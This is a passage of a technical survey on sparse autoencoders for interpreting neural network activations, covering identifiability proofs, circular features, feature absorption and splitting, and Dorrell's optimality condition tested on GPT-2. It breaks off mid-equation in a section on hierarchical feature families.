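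### From a linear code to single variables

A linear code can still mix several variables in one neuron. Zhou and Klindt proved that each neuron aligns with a single variable if there are exactly as many neurons as variables, the activations are non-negative and the network uses as little energy as possible. Their proof assumes that the label is drawn first and that each variable then follows an exponential distribution whose mean depends on the label. It also assumes that the variables are independent given the label, all labels are equally common, and the product of the means is the same for every label.

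The proof is short. Since any variable can be active while the others are zero, non-negative activations force every entry of A to be non-negative. The network's variance within each label is fixed at C on average, so it can't save energy just by shrinking its activations. For exponential variables the average squared activity is then

2C + 2 Σⱼ Σᵢ﹤ₖ AⱼᵢAⱼₖ E[μᵢμₖ],

where μᵢ is the mean of variable i for a given label. No term in the sum is negative, so the energy is lowest when each neuron has a weight on only one variable. As in the work of Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, the variables here are range independent, since any combination of positive values can occur.

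Training reaches this solution slowly. Only three of ten networks with five latent variables and a ReLU output reached an average correlation of 0.90 with the true variables within a million updates. All ten did with the strongest weight decay tried, and the average correlation was about 0.99.

Zhou and Klindt then broke the assumptions one at a time, keeping the same weight decay. Flipping the sign of latent values reduced the correlation to 0.770 when the probability of a flip was 0.1, and to 0.049 when it was 0.5. Allowing negative activations reduced the correlation only to 0.968, although the proof requires activations to be non-negative. Making the latent variables correlate at 0.5, given the label, also had little effect.

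They take a different approach to superposition. Suppose the labels depend on r sparse variables only through a smaller number r′ of combinations, A*z, that at most k variables are active at once, and that A* has a spark greater than 2k. If the network has at least r′ dimensions, its own matrix A maps exactly the same codes to zero as A* does. The two matrices therefore have the same spark, so each activation (leaving out ν) has only one code with k or fewer active variables.

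This only partly explains why SAEs succeed, though Zhou and Klindt present it as an explanation. The theorem guarantees that the codes are unique given A, but an SAE also has to find A.

Their experiment shows the difference. It used 16 variables in eight dimensions, with one to three variables active at a time. With access to A, a sparse decoder recovered the codes almost perfectly, while an ordinary linear decoder explained only about half of the variance. Without access to A, dictionary learning reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active and did notably worse when more were active. When only one variable is active, one input per variable is enough to identify the dictionary, so the imperfect correlation in that case presumably comes from the learning algorithm.

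Zhou and Klindt also looked at real activations. The true variables are unknown there, so they tested a consequence of recovery. If two networks have recovered the same variables, a neuron that is easy to interpret in one should have a counterpart in the other. For each neuron, they compared an automatic interpretability score with the neuron's highest correlation to any neuron in the other network.

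| Systems compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Four vision models | Positive relation for all twelve ordered pairs |
| GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama | Positive but weaker |
| Visual cortex of two macaques | r = 0.158 (p = 0.099) and r = 0.135 (p = 0.312) |

The macaque results are not statistically significant. The results for the artificial networks are what one would expect if the variables were recovered, but they are weak evidence that they were. Two networks could also share neurons that respond to the same easily described combination of variables, and neither score measures whether activations are linear in any variable.

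### Concepts that need several dimensions

Even a linear code can use several directions for one concept. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Reducible features might include location, which could split into independent latitude and longitude, and "breed of dog", which could split into breeds that never occur together.

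"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" looked for irreducible features by grouping SAE components with similar directions and reconstructing the activations from one group at a time. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week were arranged in order around a circle, and so were the months of the year. GPT-2 also had a circle for the years of the twentieth century. Intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B gave evidence that these models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

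A circle still fits X = AZ if we describe each point by two variables, cos θ and sin θ, but any other pair of perpendicular axes works as well. For points spread evenly around a circle, the two sides of the first condition from Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues are equal for every w, so every rotation of the axes uses the same energy. We can identify the plane, but it has no true pair of axes to recover.

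An SAE is likely to return a different set of directions. Its codes are non-negative, so it needs at least three directions to reach every point in the plane, and using more lowers its sparsity penalty. Suppose the circle has radius 1 and all directions have length 1. If each day has its own direction, the penalty for each day is 1. With only four directions, spaced 90 degrees apart, the penalty for a day halfway between two neighbouring directions is 1.41.

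The SAE therefore tends to split the circle into components for "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. These are easy to name, but the names don't show that the model places the days on a circle. The angles between the components' directions still contain that information, and Engels and colleagues used them to find the groups. The circles are closer to cones, with an extra direction, shared by the days, for how strongly a day is present. This may be why Shafran and colleagues found the same neurons in all seven day components.

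### What each type of SAE can isolate

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument about shape. For a component to stand for one concept, the region of activation space where the component is active has to match the region the concept occupies, and the SAE's encoder limits which regions are possible.

| Encoder | Region where a component is active | Suitable concepts |
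|---|---|---|
| ReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest |
| JumpReLU (zero below a threshold) | One side of a flat boundary | The same |
| TopK (keeps the k largest entries) | A union of pyramid-shaped regions | Those that differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

The last entry follows because k is fixed, so every input gets the same number of active components whether its concept varies in two dimensions or fifty.

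Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters so that no straight line could separate them from the others. They scored components by F1, which is 1 when a component is active on every point of a cluster and nowhere else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU components scored 1 on a separable cluster and at most 0.5 on an inseparable one. In 128 dimensions, they used five clusters that varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the number of dimensions the cluster varied in, whereas the other designs used more components for clusters that varied in more dimensions.

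They also designed SpaDE, an SAE without these two limits. Each of its components has a reference point, and the code depends on how close the activation is to each of these points. The entries of a code add up to 1, but the number of non-zero entries can vary. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the two-dimensional test. On activations from the vision model DINOv2 for ten classes of image, its best components matched the classes more closely than those of the other SAEs, and a few matched perfectly.

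Each point in these tests belongs to only one cluster, as Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge. An activation in X = AZ can contain several variables at once, so assigning points to clusters is a different problem from recovering the variables. A flat boundary can also separate clusters much more easily in a real layer than in the plane. In m dimensions, it can separate any one of m + 1 small clusters in general position from the rest, and m is often in the thousands.

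Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays by recombining related SAE components, although no single component represented it. Hindupur and colleagues' conclusion that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all" is therefore too strong if one looks at groups of components as well as single ones.

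## Why variables that occur together are merged, absorbed or split

An SAE's result depends on its training objective as well as its encoder. Even with the best possible codes, the objective favours some dictionaries over others. It is most likely to favour the wrong ones when variables occur together, and two variables are enough to show this.

### A variable that never occurs alone

Let perpendicular unit vectors v₁ and v₂ represent two variables. Each variable has size 1 when it is active, and the second is active only when the first is. The true dictionary contains v₁ and v₂. Another dictionary keeps v₁ but replaces v₂ with the normalised sum, (v₁ + v₂)/√2. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, so the only difference is the sum of the code's entries.

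| Input | True dictionary | Merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| v₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| v₁ and v₂ | 2 | 1.41 |

The merged dictionary has a lower loss, for the same reason as in the labrador example. Changing the penalty λ doesn't give the true dictionary the lower loss. With the shrinkage described in the first section, a component of strength s has a loss of λs − λ²/4. The loss for an input with both variables is therefore 2λ − λ²/2 under the true dictionary and 1.41λ − λ²/4 under the merged one. The merged loss is smaller for every λ up to 2. Between 2 and 2.83, only the merged component activates, and above 2.83 neither dictionary activates anything.

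### How much separate data is enough

Now let v₂ sometimes occur alone. To reconstruct it exactly, the merged dictionary would have to subtract v₁ from the merged direction, and codes can't be negative. The best it can do is use the merged direction by itself, which leaves a squared error of at least 0.5. If v₂ occurs alone on b inputs and together with v₁ on c inputs, then for λ below 1.41 the true dictionary has the lower loss when

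b(0.5 − 0.29λ) > c(0.59λ − 0.25λ²).

| Penalty λ | Inputs with v₂ alone needed per 100 with both |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 65 |
| 1 | 162 |

With a small penalty, a few separate examples are enough. With a large one, v₂ has to occur alone more often than with v₁.

There are also dictionaries in between, and one of them is usually better than both. Turn the second direction from v₂ towards v₁ by a small angle φ, in radians. On inputs with both variables, the sum of the code falls by about φ. On inputs with v₂ alone, the squared error rises by only about φ², which is much smaller. Some lean therefore always pays, and the best angle is about λc/(2b) as long as that is small. With λ = 0.1 and b equal to c, it is about 3°. (An SAE's learned offset can cancel the lean when the variables are independent, but not when they are positively correlated.)

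### Conjunctions of independent variables

The problem gets worse with a third component, because the dictionary can then keep v₁ and v₂ and add their normalised sum. This lowers the penalty on every input with both variables from 2 to 1.41 and doesn't raise it on any other input. The variables don't need to be correlated. If they are independent and each is on for 5% of inputs, both are on for one input in 400, and the added component lowers the penalty on each of those. The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries don't rule this out, because they cover only comparisons between dictionaries with the true number of directions.

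A standard encoder can compute these codes. If x₁ and x₂ are the values of the two variables, each 0 or 1, the three components are ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and √2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The first component is now active only when v₁ occurs without v₂.

A real dictionary has a limited number of components, so using one for a conjunction can leave another variable without one. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that an SAE may learn the conjunction instead of the missing variable. In Till's example, two variables are common and a third is rare. An SAE with three components may learn one for each common variable and one for their conjunction, leaving none for the rare variable.

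A component for a missing variable of size 1 lowers the loss by (1 − λ/2)² each time the variable occurs. A component for the conjunction lowers it by 0.59λ − 0.25λ² each time the pair occurs. The conjunction is therefore the better use of a component once the pair is about 16 times as common as the missing variable at λ = 0.1, or about 170 times as common at λ = 0.01.

A wider dictionary has enough components to include the third variable, but the SAE may not use them for that. Till points out that the two common variables will usually occur in varying proportions, and that the SAE can use the extra components for further combinations of them, such as one direction for "mostly the first" and another for "mostly the second".

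Till used this to reinterpret a result from Bricken and colleagues. Their dictionary of 512 directions had one component for the word "the" in mathematical prose. Their dictionary of 16,384 directions had one component for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the network has many fine-grained variables, which small dictionaries summarise. On Till's account, the network may have only a variable for "the" and others for the mathematical field, and the SAE learns their conjunctions. The calculation above partly supports Till, because it shows that the objective would produce such components even if the network had no fine-grained variables. Finding these components is therefore weak evidence that the network has fine-grained variables.

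As a remedy, Till proposed a second penalty on the cosine similarity between learned directions. One reader tried this on a one-layer model with 8,192 components. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active components, but this doesn't show that the penalty finds the right directions. Till also suggested checking whether the direction for "the in mathematical prose" is roughly the sum of the directions for "the" and for "mathematical prose". But this could also be true if the network stored the combination as a variable of its own, in a direction that overlaps with the other two.

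### Shapes and colours

Three weeks after Till's post, toy experiments tested the argument on four variables, which we can think of as two shapes and two colours. Every input had exactly one shape and one colour. A small network compressed the variables into two dimensions, with the shapes at opposite ends of one axis and the colours at opposite ends of the other. SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned the diagonals, each of which combines a shape with a colour.

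In the first dataset, the shape and the colour always had the same strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal. A reader objected that the diagonals were therefore the natural variables of the data, and the experimenter agreed that the post had misidentified the true variables. The SAEs had found all the variables in the data.

The second dataset is more informative because its data do determine the axes. The two strengths were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so the activations filled a square. ICA would recover the two coordinates because they are independent and not Gaussian. The SAEs still returned the diagonals, even more cleanly than in the first dataset, because the diagonals have a lower sparsity penalty on average. For strengths x and y, the code's entries add up to x + y with the axes, which averages 1. With the diagonals they add up to √2 times the larger of x and y,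 which averages 0.94.

A third version included inputs with only a shape or only a colour. On these inputs, the axes give a lower loss than the diagonals (0.5 against 0.71), so their average loss is lower once such inputs make up more than about 22% of the data. The SAEs still didn't reliably find the axes at 75%, so the failure there came from training rather than the objective. Till's extra penalty didn't help either, which is unsurprising because the diagonals are as perpendicular to each other as the axes are.

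### Absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when one variable implies another, and named the result absorption. They first trained SAEs with four components on four perpendicular variables in 50 dimensions. One variable was on for 25% of inputs and the others for 5% each. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the second variable (the child) could occur only with the first (the parent), the child's component also took on the parent's direction, and the parent's component stopped activating whenever the child occurred. The other two variables were unaffected.

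They also proved that absorption lowers the loss. The degree of absorption, δ, runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The parent's component reads the direction f₁ − δf₂ and writes f₁, while the child's component reads f₂ and writes f₂ + δf₁. The reconstruction is exact for every δ. On inputs with both variables, the code's entries add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls as δ increases.

The proof lets the child's direction grow longer than one, which overstates how much absorption lowers the sum. If we rescale the direction to length one, the sum becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²). As δ rises from 0 to 1, this sum keeps decreasing, though from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1, so the conclusion stands.

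Absorption doesn't have to be complete. In another experiment, the parent's strength varied a little. The table shows some inputs and the resulting codes.

| Parent | Child | Parent's component | Child's component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a child direction that is tilted about 38° towards the parent. Whenever the child is present, its component adds about 0.78 along the parent's direction, and the parent's component adds the rest. If the parent is weaker than 0.78, the parent's component stays at zero because it can't subtract the excess.

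Chanin and colleagues also let the child occur without the parent 5% of the time. The child's component then had a value of 1.05 when both were present and 0.95 when the child was alone. The parent's component fell from 1.00 when the parent was alone to 0.67 when both were present. A lean of about 18° gives almost exactly these values. The two-variable calculation predicts this partial lean.

They looked for absorption in a real model using the first letters of words, because the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts asking for a word's first letter and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labels, to read that letter from the activations. They then compared the probe with the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for this model.

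In one SAE from layer 3, component 6510 appears to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't activate on the word "short". Instead, component 1085 activates, which responds to variants of "short". Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of component 6510's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as component 6510 usually is, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction.

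The model uses that contribution. Removing component 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer for "short", but when Chanin and colleagues first took the probe's direction out of the component, removing the rest had no significant effect. A network would also produce these results if it stored "short" as a single variable, in a direction that happened to overlap with the direction for S.

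They then counted such cases automatically. For each letter, they looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of the letter's main components activated. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other component had a much larger effect on the answer than any other and its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe. Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and several they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The count is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several components absorb the letter together. The method also doesn't work after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information to another position in the text.

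### One attribute in ten pieces

Splitting can also happen without a hierarchy. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is the name that occurs once. The model finds it partly by using whether that name came first or second, an attribute with only two values.

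They used labels to compute a direction for each value, averaging the activations with that value and subtracting the overall average. Swapping one of these directions for the other changed the model's answers much as replacing the real activations did. The SAEs trained on the same activations had no such pair of components. In one attention head, they split the attribute into ten or more components, each active on a small set of sentences with nothing obvious in common. SAEs trained from other random starting points or on other samples of sentences produced more similar components than chance would explain, so overfitting does not fully explain the split.

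Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with activations drawn from two round Gaussian clouds. For any sparsity penalty, and even with unlimited data, a randomly initialised SAE with enough components has a lower loss than the natural solution of one component per cloud.

Suppose, for example, that a single variable produces the activations (1, t) and (1, −t), where t is a small random variation. One component along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of t². Two components, one through each point, leave no error and increase the sum of the code from 1 to √(1 + t²), which is an increase of at most t²/2. The split dictionary therefore has the lower loss for any λ below 2, however small t is and even if the variation is only noise.

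Makelov and colleagues avoid calling this a failure of the SAE, since the attribute may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations. But it is a failure if the goal is to find the variable the model uses, since one swap is enough to change that variable with the labelled directions.

### Dorrell's condition

These cases have a common cause, which Dorrell expressed as a single condition. The condition applies to any data, whether or not a sparse model generated them, and describes the ideal optimum, where no encoder restricts the codes. The loss is the usual SAE loss with 2λ in place of λ, so λ here is half the λ in the calculations above.

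Take a dictionary that might be optimal, and add to component d's code a small mixture of the other components' codes. On inputs where d was off, the result may be negative. The whole code of component d then has to move up until it is non-negative again, which increases the penalty on every input. The dictionary survives the test if, for every possible mixture, this cost is at least as large as what the change saves. Dorrell proves that this is so exactly when, for every component d,

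−(cos θ_d1, …, cos θ_dr) ∈ conv{ z̄ᵢ / |min z̄| : d is off on input i }.

Here θ_dj is the angle between the directions of components d and j, and z̄ᵢ is the code of input i after subtracting each component's average. Each entry is divided by the absolute value of its component's lowest centred value, and conv is the convex hull.

The condition is easier to read if we add 1 to every entry. Each component is off on some input, so its lowest centred value is minus its average, and the condition becomes

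(1 − cos θ_d1, …, 1 − cos θ_dr) ∈ conv{ zᵢ / average of z : d is off on input i }.

For two components d and j that are sometimes off together, this reduces to an inequality. The highest value that j reaches while d is off, divided by j's average over all the data, must be at least 1 − cos θ. The same must hold with d and j exchanged.

### Which variables pass

Sparse independent variables easily meet this condition. If j is on for 5% of inputs, always with size 1, its highest value is 20 times its average, while 1 − cos θ is at most 2. More generally, a form of the range independence from the previous section is enough, so strongly correlated variables can also meet the condition.

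Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", pass under mild conditions. Suppose that category j occurs with probability qⱼ and that some inputs belong to no category. The hull for category k then contains the required point if and only if

Σ qⱼ(1 − cos θ_kj) ≤ 1,

where the sum runs over the other categories. For perpendicular directions, the left side is the total probability of the other categories, which is always below 1. If at least half of the inputs belong to no category, the condition holds for any directions at all. If every input belongs to some category, it fails whenever the directions are perpendicular or closer together.

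For separable data, in which every variable has a pure input and some inputs have no active variable, Dorrell gives a sufficient condition of the same form, with qⱼ replaced by the variable's average divided by its size on the pure input. If the directions are perpendicular and the pure inputs have typical sizes, the sum is the average number of other variables active at once, and the condition requires it to be at most 1. The SAE with the "short" component has about 59 active components per input. Data with this many active variables may still pass, since inputs with several active variables can only enlarge the hull, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

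A strict hierarchy always violates the inequality if the two directions differ. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the highest value of "labrador" on those inputs is zero. The inequality then requires 1 − cos θ to be zero, so the directions must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a component for all dogs and one for labradors. Splitting and absorption both avoid this conflict by making the components mutually exclusive.

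Dorrell checked the condition by training two-component dictionaries on small datasets that differed in the angle between the variables. The components mixed the variables only where the condition predicted they would.

The condition is necessary for a dictionary to be the best one, but not sufficient. A single text in which the child occurs alone can be enough for a dictionary to pass. But if such texts are too rare for the size of the penalty, a merged dictionary still has the lower loss, as the two-variable calculation showed.

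### What an optimal dictionary can leave out

A similar condition applies to what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Suppose the errors contain a missing variable s with variance σ² and direction u. Then for every component d, with direction w_d, the optimum requires

−w_d·u ∈ λ conv{ s̄ᵢ / σ² : d is off on input i },

where s̄ᵢ is the value of s on input i minus its average. A missing variable that varies widely while each component is off can therefore stay missing, and a stronger penalty makes this easier.

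A variable that is missing from the dictionary is more likely to distort another component if its parent is in the dictionary. If the dictionary has a component for "dog" but none for "labrador", the "dog" component has to take on some of the labrador direction, even if the two true directions are perpendicular. Suppose that half of all dogs are labradors and that both variables have size 1. Ignoring the penalty and the offset, the single direction with the smallest error leans 32° from "dog" towards "labrador". The component still activates on all dogs, so checking only when it activates would not reveal the error.

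Dorrell's example of a looser hierarchy is "yellow", which might reach full strength only in the daytime and be weak otherwise. The absence of "yellow" disturbs a "daytime" component only when the directions for "yellow" and "daytime" point away from each other.

In the sentences about Mary and John, Makelov and colleagues studied an attention head whose activations carry both the name that occurs once and the name that occurs twice. Removing either changes the model's output by a similar amount. Over a wide range of settings, the SAEs learned many components for names that occur once but few for names that occur twice. The directions for names that occur once are slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, components for the repeated names began to appear. A slightly weaker variable can therefore be missing from the dictionary even if it is equally important to the model.

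### One component per ray

A wider dictionary leaves less out, but under this objective it doesn't converge on the true variables. If two components with different directions are active on an input, a single component pointing from the offset b to the reconstruction would give the same result with less total activation, because a straight line is the shortest path between two points. With no limit on the number of components, the best dictionary therefore activates at most one per input. Several inputs can share a component only if they lie on the same ray from b.

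Dorrell shows that the narrowest dictionary that achieves the lowest possible loss has one component for each ray needed to reach every activation more than λ away from b. Activations closer than that get a code of zero. As λ goes to zero, b becomes the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. A dictionary is already wide enough if, at a local optimum, no input has a reconstruction error longer than λ. In that case, adding a component can't lower the loss, and the optimum is global.

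The number of rays can be small. When Dorrell fitted 30 components to cross-shaped data, only four became active. But when variables are either on or off, each combination that occurs usually has its own ray, so 20 independent variables can need up to 1,048,575 components. If the variables' sizes vary continuously, the number of components needed has no limit. From a component in such a dictionary, we can tell that one exact mixture occurred, but not which variables made it up.

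Some components of SAEs trained on Gemma 2 come in pairs that point in opposite directions, with each component active on 10 to 50% of inputs. These pairs arise because one dimension has only two rays, one on each side of b. For a single quantity, b is the median when λ is small. If more than half of the inputs have the lowest value, that value is the median, and one component covers everything above it. Otherwise there are inputs on both sides of the median, and the dictionary needs one component for each side. The pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative codes.

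One of Till's readers had already said that unlimited width would allow perfect reconstruction and perfect sparsity while discarding all the structure in the data. Till doubted that a real SAE could achieve this, because a single-layer encoder can't easily keep a component inactive for activations that are near its direction but not on it. Dorrell's result assumes ideal codes, so it doesn't resolve this doubt.

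### The test on GPT-2

The condition can be checked on a real SAE because it involves only the learned directions and codes. Dorrell used a public SAE with 24,576 components, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. On about 65,000 tokens from the same source, roughly 3,700 components were active more than 0.5% of the time. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these components violated the condition. Dorrell also found no violations among 77 million pairs after lowering the threshold to 0.2%, or in any of the larger sets tested, which had up to 100 components.

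The condition did fail when Dorrell applied the same SAE to other layers, which it reconstructs less well.

| Layer | Variance not explained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training) | 0.14 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

All of these violations were strict hierarchies. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 involved a single component that is active on every token near the start of a text. Any component that is active only near the start therefore looks like its child. At layer 8, the same component is active on only 6 to 38% of those tokens.

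Changing the text had a similar effect. English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. For example, one component responds to French words in English text. On French Wikipedia, it is active so often that a component for "as" and "like" never activates without it. On English web pages, when the grammar components in such pairs activate, they almost always do so without their supposed parents. The SAE's errors also met their own condition on ordinary text, including French and German, but not always on code.

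These results suggest that the SAE is close enough to an optimum for the theory to apply, and that the condition can be used, with little compute, as a warning that an SAE no longer fits its data. They are not evidence that the SAE found the network's variables, because absorption removes strict hierarchies from a dictionary, and a dictionary full of absorbed variables would therefore pass too. The test is also lenient, since a single token with the child on and the parent off can be enough to pass. It also left out the rarest components, which are the most likely to be children.

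### What can break a tie

The remedy for variables that merely tend to occur together is data in which one occurs without the other. In the first calculation, with λ = 0.1, about 12 texts with the second variable alone per 100 with both are enough for the true dictionary to beat the merged one. Lowering the penalty λ reduces this number but also weakens the pressure towards sparse codes.

No such data exist when one variable implies the other. For example, every labrador is a dog, and every "short" starts with S. One could instead change the objective, as Matryoshka SAEs do by training nested dictionaries of several sizes together. Chanin and colleagues suggest that comparing the encoder and decoder might reveal the hierarchy, though they note that the two can differ for other reasons. Under absorption, the parent component's encoder includes the child's direction with a negative sign, and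 the child component's decoder includes the parent's direction.

Another way to separate variables that occur together is to compare pairs of inputs. A sparse shift autoencoder learns a sparse code for the difference between two activations rather than for a single activation. In the example from the first section, a text about a poodle has activation (2, 0) and a text about a labrador has (3, 1). Subtracting the first from the second gives (1, 1), which is the direction of "labrador" alone, even though no single text has an activation in that direction.

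The table gives the cost of three kinds of pair, using directions of length one and counting negative entries by their size.

| Change between the two texts | Difference | True dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle to labrador | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 5.16 |
| No dog to poodle | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| No dog to labrador | (3, 1) | 3.41 | 3.16 |

The true dictionary now has the lower total unless pairs of the last kind are about 15 times as common as pairs of the first kind. Ordinary SAEs compare every text with a fixed offset, so in effect they use only the last two kinds of pair.

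Pairs help only if their differences are sparse in the network's own variables. A network that stored labradors and other dogs as two separate variables would produce the same difference of (1, 1) by turning one variable off and the other on. The method would then return a direction for "labrador" that the network doesn't have.

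## How dictionary size and sparsity change what is recovered

The theorems about sparse dictionaries assume that we know how many latent variables there are and how many can be active at once. For a real network we know neither, so anyone who trains an SAE has to guess both numbers. A wrong guess about either can change the directions the SAE learns.

### Larger dictionaries and smaller pieces

Bricken and colleagues found that components split as a dictionary grows. One component for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. There may be no correct dictionary size if components keep splitting at every size.

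In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find a set of components that is unique, complete and atomic (no component breaks down into others). They compared eight SAEs, ranging in size from 768 to 98,304 components, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small.

To test completeness, they added single components from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. A component whose direction had a cosine below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE usually lowered the error, so it carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. Of the 1,536 components in the second-smallest SAE, 657 fell below this threshold, including one for the phrase "make sure". Components with a closer match usually raised the error, because the smaller SAE then represented the same information twice. Larger SAEs therefore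 contain both new components and altered versions of those in smaller SAEs.

Training a second SAE on the directions of the first tests whether those directions are atomic. One such "meta-SAE", with 2,304 directions, rebuilt each of 49,152 learned directions from about four of its own. It broke the direction for Albert Einstein into parts such as scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction out of five 73% of the time.

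However, the decompositions explained only 55% of the variance of the directions. The rest may be noise, or it may include something specific to Einstein. As with "the" in mathematical prose, the network could still store Einstein as a separate variable.

### Smaller exact dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that SAEs can vary in this way even if the network has a fixed set of true variables. They assume that X = AZ, with r latent variables, at most K of which are active on any input.

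They define a dictionary as a set of n directions of length one, together with a rule that gives each input a non-negative code with at most k non-zero entries. The directions B must also satisfy

‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for every v with at most 2k non-zero entries, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. This is the lower half of restricted isometry, so the codes are unique and no 2k directions are linearly dependent.

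The classical uniqueness theorems compare the true dictionary only with rivals of the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues allow both to differ. They assume that every combination of K variables occurs, in proportions so varied that no finite number of smaller subspaces contains all the codes. They then prove three things about any dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly:

- It can't have k below K.
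- If n = r and k = K, it is the true dictionary, up to order.
- If n is below r, then k is at least 2K.

The last result is easy to see when K = 1, because the data then lie on r rays. A dictionary with fewer than r directions has no direction along at least one ray, so inputs on that ray need two components.

For larger K, the proof works by counting the rival components that a group of variables uses. Any K variables lie in the span of some k rival directions, so together they use at most k rival components. Any 2K variables are linearly independent, so they use at least 2K. Peng and colleagues show that if k is less than 2K, these two facts imply that a group of variables of any size uses at least as many rival components as it has members. By Hall's marriage theorem, each variable can then be matched with a different rival component, so n is at least r.

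Doubling is only the minimum. For almost every true dictionary in d dimensions, an exact rival with more than d components needs

k ≥ 1 + (d − 1)(r − n)/r.

In 3,072 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% too few components would need more than 300 active components to reconstruct some inputs exactly. Merging variables to save components therefore greatly reduces sparsity on those inputs. Real SAEs avoid this by leaving some variables out.

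### Common variables first

The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, describes which variables an undersized dictionary keeps. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which variable i is active, with the most common variable first. The tail mass

T(n) = pₙ₊₁ + … + p_r

is the total for the variables that would be left over if the dictionary contained only the n most common ones. The dictionary recovers variable i if

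pᵢ ≥ C·T(n),

where C doesn't depend on n or r. Recovery means that some component points in nearly the right direction and, above some threshold, is active on nearly the right inputs.

The theorem assumes that exactly K variables are active on every input and that the dictionary uses the same K. Whenever one variable is active, each other variable must be inactive at least a fixed share of the time. The sizes of the active variables must cover all combinations of values from 0 to 1. The dictionary's squared error need only be within a constant factor of the lowest possible.

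The proof starts from the dictionary that keeps the n most common true directions. Its error is at most K·T(n), so a near-optimal dictionary also has an error of that order. If the frequency of variable i is much higher than K·T(n), the near-optimal dictionary must reconstruct most combinations that include i almost exactly. For each of these combinations, it needs K directions with nearly the same span as the true ones. Intersecting these spans leaves the direction of variable i, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof.

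Suppose pᵢ is proportional to i^(−α) for some α above 1. The tail mass then shrinks like n^(1−α), and the theorem guarantees recovery of on the order of n^(1−1/α) variables. For α = 2 this is the square root of n, so a dictionary with 131,072 components would be guaranteed to recover about 362 variables, up to a constant factor, or about 0.3% of the number of components.

With K = 32, the formulas in the proof give a constant C above 10³⁰⁰⁰, so the theorem guarantees nothing at any size anyone could train. It is more useful for predicting the order in which variables appear.

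In simulations by Peng and colleagues, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the variables than the theorem guarantees. The data had 512 dimensions and were generated from 4,096 variables, eight of them active at a time, and the SAEs had 128 to 4,096 components. For α = 1.6, the theorem guarantees the recovery of about 17 variables at a width of 2,048. In the simulation, between 93.6% and 96.1% of each SAE's components had a counterpart with similar activations in every larger SAE.

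### Families of variables

Hierarchies break the rule that every variable is sometimes off when another is on, because "dog" is always on when "labrador" is. The third theorem covers families of one parent and two children, in which exactly one child is active whenever the parent is. The condition becomes pᵢ ≥ C·T(⌊n/3⌋), where pᵢ is now the share of inputs on which family i is active and the tail mass is counted over families. When it holds, the dictionary has one component that activates with the parent and a separate one for each child.

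This theorem doesn't guarantee the directions, because for any λ above zero

a_p z_p + a_c z_c = a_p(z_p + λz_c) + (a_c − λa_p)z_c,

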